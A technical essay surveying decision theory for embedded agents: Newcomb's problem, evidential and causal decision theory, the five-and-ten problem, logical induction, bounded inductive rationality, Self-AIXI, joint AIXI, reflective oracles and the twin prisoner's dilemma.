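one box: q × 1,000,000

both boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. Nozick gave both arguments, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes each of them as seemingly valid.

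*Evidential decision theory* adopts the calculation with conditional probabilities. It tells the agent to choose the action a with the highest

Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

where s runs over the possible states of the world, and P(s | a) is P(s and a)/P(a). The action counts as a piece of news, and the agent picks the action that would be the best news.

*Causal decision theory* holds the contents of the box fixed. In David Lewis's version, from 1981, the agent maximises

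Σ P(K) × U(a, K)

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. In Newcomb's problem, one such hypothesis is that the million is in the box whatever the agent does, and another is that the box is empty whatever it does. The probabilities of these hypotheses don't change from one action to the next. Robert Stalnaker had already suggested a similar repair in 1972. He replaced P(s | a) with the probability that s would be the case if the agent were to do a.

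The theories usually lead to the same choice. Smoking is evidence of a shorter life because it causes one, so the shorter life is a reason not to smoke under both theories. They can lead to different choices when an action is evidence of something it doesn't cause.

Evidential decision theory favours one box even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor is right with probability r, the theory favours one box when r × 1,000,000 exceeds (1 − r) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which means r above 0.5005. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that people could actually set up Newcomb's problem with predictions of such modest quality, and that it would be rational to take both boxes in that case.

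### The case for each theory

The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. If a thousand agents of each kind played, the one-boxers would leave with an average of about $990,000 and the two-boxers with about $11,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual reply that the game rewards irrationality. Each one-boxer who found a million could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, and the two-boxers were poorer because of what the predictor had put in the boxes.

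Some philosophers think this reply fails if the predictor is certain to be right, since the agent is then choosing between a million and a thousand. Howard Sobel disagreed, arguing that even with a perfect predictor, someone who gets the million would have got more by taking the other box too. The dispute is partly about whether to compare agents who choose differently, as one-boxers do, or to compare what a single agent could get from the boxes as they stand, as two-boxers do.

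Medical cases make a more persuasive argument for causal decision theory. Suppose a gene causes both a liking for a certain chewing gum and a serious illness, while the gum itself is harmless. Chewing has a utility of 1 and the illness −100. The illness affects 80% of chewers and 20% of everyone else. Under evidential decision theory, the expected utility of chewing is 1 − 80 = −79 and that of abstaining is −20. An agent following the theory would therefore give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about its genes, which seems clearly wrong.

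Evidential decision theorists reply that if the gene works by giving people a craving, an agent that knows whether it has the craving already knows most of what its choice could reveal about the gene. Among people with the same craving, chewers may be no more likely to fall ill than abstainers. This reply works only if the agent can observe the craving.

Evidential decision theory can also lead an agent to refuse free information. If the agent could look inside the opaque box before choosing, it would then take both boxes whatever it saw. Deciding to look is therefore evidence that the predictor left the box empty, so the agent's expected payoff is about $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't. It would even pay to avoid looking, whereas the agents in Good's theorem always seek free evidence.

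Causal decision theory also recommends bad choices in some cases. The philosopher Arif Ahmed described a bet on the distant past, in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything. Let D be the claim that the past has determined that you will take the cautious bet. The cautious bet wins $1 if D is true and loses $10 if it is false. The bold bet wins $10 if D is true and loses $1 if it is false. You can't affect the past, and the bold bet leaves you $9 better off whether D is true or false, so causal decision theory recommends it. But D is true exactly when you take the cautious bet, so you are certain to win $1 if you take that bet and to lose $1 if you take the bold one.

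Kment concludes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory, that Ahmed's examples support evidential decision theory, and that only a new theory can get all the cases right. The gum and the bet on the past do seem to support different theories, and it is hard to see how either of the two older theories could get both right without an extra assumption.

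### What each theory asks of a predictor

An evidential agent can base much of its prediction on records of earlier players. If 990 of 1,000 earlier one-boxers found the million, Laplace's rule gives the agent a probability of (990 + 1)/(1,000 + 2), or about 0.989, of finding it too if it one-boxes. Its world model doesn't need to include the reason the choice and the money go together, but the agent must use the right comparison group, as the gum-craving example shows. It must also assign every action a probability above zero, because P(s and a)/P(a) is undefined when P(a) = 0.

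A causal agent needs more than the records, because it has to know which parts of the world its choice can affect, just as the farmer with the barometer had to know that the weather moves the needle. In Newcomb's problem, that causal knowledge is enough, since the agent would make the same choice whatever the value of q.

What causal decision theory recommends can also depend on how the other party makes its forecast. Suppose the other party runs an exact simulation of the agent, and the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the million to go into the box. With an even chance of being either, taking one box raises the expected payout by $500,000 because the agent may be the simulation, and lowers the payout by $500 because the agent may be the original. Causal decision theory then recommends taking one box, provided the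 agent cares about the original's payout even if it is the simulation.

### Deciding before the prediction

Causal decision theorists can accept that a rational agent would try to become a one-boxer before the predictor makes its forecast, because becoming one then would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. They add that leaving the $1,000 behind is still irrational when the time comes to choose.

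*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this gap between the plan and the act. The agent follows the policy its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the idea with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then announces his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by being accurate, and he reasons well about Alice.

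Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob announces 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, and Bob expects her to hide every card, he announces 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. An updateless agent still hides the low card, because showing every low card loses more on average. If Alice always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, and she loses a full dollar each time she has one. That policy loses 50 cents on average, while never showing any card loses 25 cents.

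However, the theory assumes that the agent's earlier self had already thought of every possibility. The farmer who had never considered that someone might buy standing crops has no earlier policy about such offers. Demski and Garrabrant raise this objection for any agent that is smaller than its world and has to think of new possibilities over time.

### How an agent can prove that it should take the $5

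In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Unlike Newcomb's problem, it involves no predictor or hidden box. The choice becomes difficult if the agent is an *embedded agent*, a part of the world it reasons about, and works out the consequences of its actions by proving theorems about its own program.

Demski and Garrabrant's agent knows both its own source code and that of its small universe, which pays out the value of the bill the agent takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form

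"if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y"

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. This looks sensible, but if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5.

In the logic the agent uses, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If A is false, the whole statement is true whatever B says, and logicians call it vacuously true. Now let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The agent's logic allows the following argument:

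1. Suppose there is a proof of S that is short enough to find.
2. Then the search will find it. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent will take the 5.
3. If the agent takes the 5, the universe pays 5, so the part of S about the 5 is true.
4. If the agent takes the 5, it doesn't take the 10, so the part of S about the 10 is vacuously true.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.

This establishes only what would follow if S had a proof, so it doesn't yet prove S. By Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a formal system of this kind that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. So the proof exists, and the agent finds it and takes the 5.

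The agent has made no logical error. It proved that if it took the 10 it would get nothing, which is true because it doesn't take the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching longer doesn't help, since it only gives the agent more time to find the proof.

The agent could instead look for any proof of what its two actions lead to, and take whichever action is better according to the first proof it finds. If it tries shorter proofs first, it will take the 10 here, because a universe this simple allows a short genuine proof. But if the universe pays the same amounts through a long calculation, a genuine proof has to follow the whole calculation. The agent then finds a spurious proof first, because that proof can skip the calculation and is therefore shorter.

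In a version from the LessWrong wiki's *5-and-10*, the agent reasons that it will never take the 5, because 10 is more. "I take the 5" is therefore false, which makes "if I take the 5, I get a million" vacuously true. The agent then expects a million from doing so, and it takes the 5. Whether a program can be misled by such arguments depends on what its rules let it deduce about itself.

People don't seem to make this mistake. Someone who is sure they will take the $10 can still imagine taking the $5, perhaps with the odd thought that they would have to be blind to do it. That thought is harmless because it concerns the worse option, whereas the agent's absurd belief concerns the better option and keeps the agent from ever taking it.

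### Certainty about one's own action

An agent that uses probabilities has the same difficulty. If it is certain that it won't take the 10, then P(10) = 0, and the probability of getting nothing if it takes the 10 is

P(nothing and 10)/P(10) = 0/0

which has no value. The laws of probability then place no limit on what the agent may believe the 10 would bring.

A little uncertainty makes the fraction well defined, but the agent can still choose badly. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right one 10, but damaged circuits lead to other losses of 100. Because the agent goes right only when it is damaged, it calculates the expected utility of going right as 10 − 100 = −90, and goes left. If this calculation is its only reason for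 always going left, it gets 5 each time when it could safely have gone right and got 10.

Causal decision theory seems to avoid this, because taking the right path wouldn't damage the circuits. But to use that answer, the agent has to represent what would happen if its program did something it doesn't do. This is logically impossible for a deterministic program with known inputs, and most accounts of counterfactuals don't cover logical impossibilities. Readers find the correct answer obvious because they can swap one agent for another from outside the problem and see which earns more, but the agent has to separate itself from its world without that outside view.

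### What forced exploration repairs

A natural fix is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent takes each action with at least some small probability ε, however low it estimates that action's expected utility to be. If it faces the same choice many times, it will sometimes take the $10, receive $10, and correct its mistake.

Exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it might treat exploration rounds as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent should take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of which one it will take. An agent that reasons by proof can follow a similar rule and take any action it proves it won't take. If its logic proves only truths, it will never find such a proof.

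But exploration only shows what happens when the agent does something unexpectedly, and doing the same thing as a matter of course may have different results. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or has read the agent's program. A random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it or regards it as an aberration. The agent may therefore conclude from experience that stealing is worthwhile. But if it stole as a matter of course, the interviewer would see that it was untrustworthy and turn it down.

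### Logical induction: probabilities for unfinished calculations

An agent may also be uncertain about its choice because it hasn't finished calculating it. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a perfectly rational agent must be as sure of the digit as it is of the sum. Likewise, an agent that knows its own program and its inputs must already be sure of its choice. The chess program that had to guess the result of a deeper search was violating this requirement.

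*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops a theory of probabilities for such claims. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 0.3. A slow theorem prover proves more claims each day. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly can earn unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss.

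Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing claims of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents. As far as anyone knows, about a tenth of the digits are 7s and no quick method can predict which. A trader who sells one share in each claim will gain about 5 cents a share on average, so the trader's total profit will grow without limit. To prevent this, the reasoner has to lower its prices to about 10 cents. The price of each claim must also settle down. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains, a trader can exploit a price that keeps swinging up and down by buying whenever it is low and selling whenever it is high.

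The 2016 paper proves that an ordinary computer can run a logical inductor, although very inefficiently. If a series of programs all eventually stop, and somebody can write the series out quickly, the inductor learns to expect each one to stop, even if running it would take far longer than the time available. A logical inductor can also hold probabilities about its own probabilities. One example is the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". Traders would buy if the price were well below 50 cents, because the sentence would be true, and sell if it were well above. The price moves ever closer to 50 cents, and traders can't profit from the tiny difference that remains.

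Garrabrant and colleagues warn that their method "is not a decision-making algorithm", and that its guarantees concern the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes how an agent can go wrong if it chooses by a logical inductor's conditional expectations. One trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the 10, a bet the market cancels if the agent doesn't take the 10. The bet lowers the agent's estimate for the 10, so the agent takes the 5, and the trader gets its money back and can do the same the next day. The expert in the decision market could lie about the rejected developer for the same reason.

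This trader is a worst case, and a commenter on the post noted that a logical inductor with stricter consistency requirements would handle this problem. But the difficulty remains when the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to rely on experience.

With exploration, the agent takes the 10 in all but a small share of rounds. Garrabrant then changed the payoffs so that the agent also gets a large bonus if the predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor shares the agent's beliefs and is no cleverer than the agent. For example, suppose the bonus is 100 times the predicted probability of taking the 5, and in 1% of rounds the agent unpredictably takes whichever bill it normally doesn't.

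| Agent's usual choice | Bonus | Payoff when it takes the 5 | Payoff when it takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| The 5 | 99 | 104 | 109 |

The predictor can't tell when the agent will explore, so in the agent's data the bonus never depends on the action. Whatever the agent usually does, it finds that taking the 10 earns 5 more. So it learns to take the 10, as a two-boxer would, even though it follows evidential decision theory. It earns about 11 per round, when it could have earned about 104.

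### Bounded inductive rationality: testing promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid estimating what untaken actions would have paid. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. It considers a set of hypotheses, and each hypothesis recommends an option in every round and promises a reward for it. The agent also states an estimate of the reward it is about to get. To count as rational, it has to meet two conditions:

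- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis goes on promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the $5 gives a reward of 0.5 and the $10 a reward of 1. One hypothesis always recommends taking the $10 and predicts a reward of 1. If the agent keeps estimating less than 1, it has to test this hypothesis, and every test yields the predicted reward. The agent then has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis, so its estimate must reach 1 in all but finitely many rounds. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it must take the $10 in nearly every round. A trader's cancelled bets could keep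 Garrabrant's agent taking the $5, but this agent judges a hypothesis only by what happens when it follows the hypothesis's recommendation.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.4 loses 0.5 each time it wins with a bid of 0.9, and soon has too little wealth to win. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. For example, the top hypothesis on the list could receive 1/n in round n. That is only 0.01 in round 100, but the total by then is about 5.2 and keeps growing without limit. Discredited hypotheses therefore get further chances, but less and less often.

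In the *adversarial offer*, a harder test, option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this very problem, and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knows everything about its own program has no consistent answer. If it knows it will choose A, then B is worth 1 and it should choose B. If it knows it will choose B, then B is worth 0 and it should choose A. The auction agent avoids this contradiction because it never has to work out what B would have paid when it chose A. It learns to choose A almost every time, since the hypothesis "choose A, expect 0.5" always predicts its payoff correctly and B pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

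These agents also learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the million is there every time they take one box. The predictor must therefore predict the agent's tests as well as its ordinary choices. A predictor that knows the agent's program and history can do this, because the auction doesn't need random choices.

Researchers who study learning often require instead that an agent's regret per round shrink to zero, where regret is measured against the option that would have paid more in that round. Oesterheld and colleagues argue against this requirement with a version of Newcomb's problem in which p is the probability that the agent takes one box. Taking one box pays 1/4 + p/2, and taking both pays p/4 more than that. An agent that always takes one box earns 0.75 per round and has a regret of 0.25. An agent that always takes both earns only 0.25 but has no regret, because the two options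 pay the same when p is 0. Minimising regret would therefore lead to the lowest reward. This objection is persuasive if one judges a policy by what it earns, though a causal decision theorist could answer that regret is the right measure.

The theory provides no guidance for a decision the agent faces only once, and its guarantees hold only in the limit. An agent may bet badly on the digits of π for a long time before it learns to treat them as random. It also keeps testing hypotheses that predict high rewards, which is dangerous if one of the options is fatal. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, always recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

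### Can a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent who is deciding what to do has no use for probabilities for which option she will choose. Isaac Levi, whose slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction", later argued the same.

*Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) describes their argument about betting. If a probability is a rate at which someone is willing to bet, it should show up in the odds she accepts. Suppose the farmer values harvesting now at 60 and waiting at 46.7, and someone offers her a bet that pays a prize if she waits. If she buys it, she can wait and collect. With a prize of 20, waiting is worth 66.7 before she pays for the bet, so she would pay up to 6.7, which looks like a probability of about 1/3. With a prize of 100, she would pay up to 86.7, which looks like 0.87. The bet changes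 what she will do, so her price doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to wait.

Spohn and Levi also argued that probabilities for one's own options would be useless. To compare harvesting and waiting, the farmer needs to know how likely rain is and what each choice is worth in wet and dry weather, but not how likely she is to harvest. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi insists that this is the claim he and Spohn share, and that they don't consider such probabilities contradictory unless one adds further assumptions. AIXI fits their view, since it takes its actions as inputs and assigns them no probabilities.

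Rabinowicz and James Joyce both thought the case for the thesis that rational agents cannot assign probabilities to their own options while deliberating was weak. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hájek (2016) tries to rebut the main arguments for the thesis one by one, including those from betting and from the nature of agency, and suggests many uses for such probabilities. By Vavova's summary, he concludes that the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory and has absurd consequences.

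The betting argument shows that bets are a poor way to measure the farmer's opinion about her own choice, but she may still have one. Savage's method has a similar weakness when the value of the prize depends on the weather.

The claim of uselessness holds for the farmer and for Newcomb's problem, where q makes no difference, but not for the adversarial offer. In the adversarial offer, a causal agent values B at the probability it assigns to choosing A. If that probability is 0.8, B is worth 0.8, which is more than A, so the agent will choose B and the 0.8 was wrong. The two options are equal only at 0.5, where the agent has no reason to change its mind. Neal finds that causal decision theory can be unstable in this way in a variant of Newcomb's problem with insurance, if the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts. He argues that reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible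 decision.

Liu and Price defend Levi's thesis against Hájek on other grounds, connecting it with what philosophers call transparency. Someone who wonders whether she believes that it is raining normally answers by thinking about the weather, not by examining her own mind. Similarly, someone who wonders what she will do while she is still deciding normally answers by considering what to do. This describes ordinary deliberation well, but it is less clear that it applies to a program that can read its own source code, since reading the code gives the program another way to find out what it will do.

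*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a weaker thesis, that if an agent is free to choose, nobody can always predict its choice, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent never chooses at random. Demski and Garrabrant show how announcing a prediction can make it fail. Suppose the farmer always does the opposite of what anyone tells her she will do. However well a forecaster knows her, any prediction he tells her will be wrong, though he can be right every time if he keeps his predictions to himself. If she instead tends to do what people predict, he can steer her by choosing which prediction to announce.

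## Agents that predict their own actions along with the world

Spohn and Levi held that an agent has no use for predictions of a choice it is still making. Some systems make such predictions anyway because of how they learned. A language model trained on conversation transcripts learns to predict both speakers, and when it takes one speaker's place, it acts by sampling from its own predictions. The same model then predicts both its own actions and the world, and each action becomes part of the record from which it predicts everything else.

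### Actions mistaken for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed how this can go wrong. One box contains a prize and another contains a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A program learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

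The program forecasts the expert's results correctly, predicting a prize with certainty once the expert opens box 1. When the program has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random, because its records show each box opened half the time. It then adds this choice to the history as if the expert had made it, and again predicts a prize with certainty, although the probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. A language model has the same problem if it guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own statement as evidence that they are.

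The error can also keep a program from learning. Suppose one box is better than the other in every round: it yields a prize 70% of the time, and the other yields one 30% of the time. The expert opens the better box 90% of the time. The program opens box 1 and finds a frog. If it counts its own action as evidence, Bayes's rule gives these weights:

box 1 is better: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.135

box 2 is better: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.035

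The probability that box 1 is better has risen from 0.5 to 0.79, even though the box has just failed. After a second frog from box 1, the probability rises to 0.94.

The remedy is to treat the action as an *intervention*, something that came from outside the process in the records. In the notation of causal inference, the program uses

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. The formula omits the factor for how likely the expert was to take that action. The weights become 0.15 and 0.35, and the probability that box 1 is better falls to 0.3, as it should. To choose its next action, the program draws a value of θ from these probabilities and does what the expert would do if that value were correct, which is Thompson sampling. AIXI needs no such correction, because its actions are only inputs to its hypotheses.

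To apply the remedy, the designer has to know what causes what. If someone puts the prize in whichever box the program chooses, the choice does reveal where the prize is, yet the records could look the same in both cases. The distinction makes no difference if the program can see everything the expert saw, which Ortega and colleagues note is nearly true in some domains.

A related mistake is to choose an action by asking a sequence model which action goes with a good result. The first farmer gets 100 only by waiting when the next day turns out dry. A program trained on such records that picks the action that goes with a result of 100 will therefore always wait, even when rain is likely and harvesting is worth more on average. Conditioning on a result of 100 amounts to assuming that tomorrow will be dry.

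### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans by searching for the best action at every future step, and it repeats this search in each cycle. MuZero saves some of this work by training its policy to predict the result of its search. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues extended this idea in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Their agent, Self-AIXI, searches only one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own behaviour for later steps.

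Self-AIXI predicts percepts with a mixture over environments, as AIXI does, and predicts its own actions with a mixture over policies it might be following. It updates the first mixture on its percepts and the second on its actions. To choose an action, it calculates the expected total reward of each option, assuming it will afterwards act as the policy mixture predicts, and takes the option with the highest value. The chosen action is at least as good as the behaviour the mixture predicted, and after the agent updates the mixture on that choice, the mixture predicts better actions in future.

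For example, suppose an agent starts each round in a hall with two doors. The left door gives a reward of 0.4. The right door leads to a room with two buttons, one of which gives 1 and the other 0. The agent knows which button is which, but its self-model starts by assigning each an equal chance of being pressed. This makes the right door worth 0.5, so the agent goes through it and then presses the button that gives 1. If the self-model uses Laplace's rule, its probability that the agent will press that button next time rises to 2/3, and so does the value of the right door. Over many rounds this value approaches 1, the value AIXI would have given it from the start.

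If the left door gives 0.6 instead, the agent takes it and never enters the room. It therefore gets no evidence of how well it would choose there, and it earns 0.6 every round when it could earn 1. With a richer self-model, the agent might use its choices elsewhere to predict what it would do in the room. Catt and colleagues point out that a mixture over all computable policies could represent the improvement step itself.

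Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's if the agent's actual policy is in its mixture and the agent is "sensible off-policy". The second condition roughly means that the agent's predicted behaviour doesn't fall much further short of optimal after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. The agent that always takes the left door violates this condition. Catt and colleagues conjectured that only exotic cases violate it, but Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues report in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that Solomonoff mixtures don't satisfy it.

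*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls the assumptions behind the proof unjustified and proposes adding random exploration. With that change, the agent provably performs within a chosen margin of the best possible. In the example, a random step would eventually take the agent into the room, where it would learn that it presses the right button. The usual drawback is that a random step can also be fatal.

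In small experiments, Catt and colleagues compared practical versions of Self-AIXI and AIXI, both of which used context-tree weighting to make predictions. Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

### Joint AIXI

Self-AIXI's two mixtures are separate, so its actions teach it only about itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied what happens when a single Solomonoff mixture predicts the whole history, actions included. Their agent, *joint AIXI*, plans as AIXI does but takes its probabilities from this mixture. When it considers an action a after a history h, a hypothesis ν gets the weight

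w(ν) × ν(h, a) / ξ(h, a)

where w(ν) is the prior weight of ν and ξ is the mixture. Hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight.

Suppose an agent gives two hypotheses equal weight. Under the first, the agent presses button A with probability 0.8, and A pays with probability 0.9. Under the second, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. An agent that ignored what the hypotheses predict about its own actions would estimate the chance that A pays at 0.5. Joint AIXI applies evidential decision theory at each step, so when it considers pressing A, it raises the first hypothesis's weight to 0.8 and estimates the chance at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

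The reweighting can interfere with learning. Wyeth and Hutter considered an environment in which every percept is a reward of 0 or 1 that copies the agent's last action. AIXI learns this quickly because "copy the input" is a very short program. In joint AIXI, each program must also print the actions, which may follow no computable rule. Using the 2011 theorem about strings in which every second bit copies the one before, Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct copy does not converge to 1.

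The fix, also from the 2011 work, is to rescale the predictions so that they add up to one. If the correct percept has probability 0.6 and the wrong one 0.1, dividing both by 0.7 gives about 0.86 and 0.14. The agent then learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. So in the copying environment, the original predictor's problem is that its probabilities add up to less than one, not that it keeps believing the copy will be wrong. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

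They also describe a mixture that updates its hypotheses only on percepts, much as Ortega and colleagues recommend. This mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture does, so it can learn anything AIXI can.

The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, but Joint AIXI picks its own. Nobody knows whether it would ever produce one of the harmful sequences. These sequences are all incomputable, but Joint AIXI might still produce one because its policy is incomputable too. The danger seems slight in the copying environment, where the best action is always 1. An agent that settled on that action would produce a history simple enough for Solomonoff's predictor to learn. This argument doesn't carry over to more complex environments.

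### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI is not guaranteed to learn because the process that picks its actions is not among its hypotheses. The problem is worse when two agents try to predict each other. Suppose the first agent adds the second's policy to its hypotheses. The first agent's best policy may then change, so the second agent has to add that new policy, which may change the second agent's best policy, and so on. Both agents need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best policies for agents that use that set.

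In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found a way to build an agent that predicts its own actions along with the world. They imagined an *oracle*, a device that answers questions no computer can answer in general. The questions have the form "is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than q?", and the machine may consult the oracle too. This seems to allow a contradiction. A machine could ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either answer would then be wrong.

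A *reflective oracle* avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly q. If it answers this question by tossing a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so a random answer is allowed.

If an agent's hypotheses are machines that can consult a reflective oracle, a machine of the same kind can also do the agent's predicting and planning. The agent's hypotheses can then include its own policy and those of other agents like it. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a computer could approximate one of these oracles ever more closely, though there would be no way to tell how close the approximation was. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to define a set of policies for Self-AIXI that includes its own. It also suggests that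 Self-AIXI resembles human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

### Universes as hypotheses

Meulemans and colleagues combined these ideas. In their framework, each hypothesis is a *universe*, which gives probabilities both for the agent's next action and for the percept that follows. The agent updates its beliefs about universes on its actions as well as its percepts. It evaluates an action using the probabilities of percepts conditional on that action. It must give every possible action nonzero probability, or it would run into the same 0/0 as the agent with the $10 bill. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this.

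When an agent predicts its own actions along with the world, its actions can be evidence about other agents. Suppose a robot is about to meet another robot, and each is equally likely to be cautious or bold. The same factory made both, so the first robot thinks there is a 0.8 chance that they are the same type. If it notices that it has acted cautiously, it learns that the other robot is more likely to be cautious too.

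The universe in which both robots are cautious has a prior of 0.4. If the agent held separate beliefs about itself and the other robot, as in Self-AIXI, the prior would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Meulemans and colleagues measure the *functional similarity* in a universe by the logarithm of the ratio of these two priors, which here is log₂(0.4/0.25) = 0.68 bits. The total prediction error in a universe is at most −log₂ of its prior, so linking the beliefs lowers the limit from 2 bits to 1.32. But a universe in which one robot is cautious and the other bold has a prior of only 0.1, which raises the limit to 3.32 bits. Linked beliefs never predict worse than separate ones on average over the agent's own prior, but they can still predict worse in practice if that prior exaggerates how alike the robots are.

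A prior that favours simple universes links the agents automatically. Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. A universe containing two unrelated policies of that length takes about 2,000 bits, while one containing two copies of the same policy might take 1,010, with the extra ten bits specifying that the policy is reused. The universe with two copies therefore has about 2⁹⁹⁰ times as much weight as a universe that pairs the policy with any particular unrelated one. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always creates some link of this kind.

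The link may be weaker than this ratio suggests, because the many possible strangers could together have about a thousand times the weight of the copy. The agent would then start with about one chance in a thousand that the other agent is a copy. It would need to see about ten matching actions, each with an even chance of matching by luck, before the two possibilities became equally likely. The figure of ten bits also depends on the choice of universal machine, as AIXI's prior does.

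### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The link affects decisions as well as predictions. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself and knows that it is a copy. The two choose at the same time, and the agent gets the following rewards:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Both players run the same program on the same information, so they will make the same choice. If the agent treats its choice as evidence, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates. A causal decision theorist holds the other player's choice fixed. If q is the probability that the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1, so defecting is better by 1 whatever q is.

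Now suppose the agent isn't sure that the other player is a copy. Let α be the probability that it is, and r the probability that a stranger would cooperate. For an agent that reasons evidentially,

cooperate: 2α + 2(1 − α)r

defect: α + (1 − α)(1 + 2r) = 1 + 2(1 − α)r

Cooperating is better if α is greater than 1/2, whatever r is.

Meulemans and colleagues considered two such agents that play repeatedly and care only about the current round, so neither cooperates to avoid retaliation. They are in fact identical, but neither knows it. Suppose both start with α = 0.1. They defect at first, and because they always make the same move, each round is further evidence that they are copies. If a stranger would have had a 0.14 chance of defecting in all of the first three rounds, then after those rounds the probability of a copy is

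0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.14) = 0.44

If the chance of a stranger defecting in all of the first four rounds is 0.07, each agent's probability that the other is a copy rises to 0.61 after the fourth round, and both cooperate from the fifth round on. But if at least one stranger in nine would defect forever, this probability never rises above 1/2 and both agents always defect. Whether they cooperate therefore depends on their prior.

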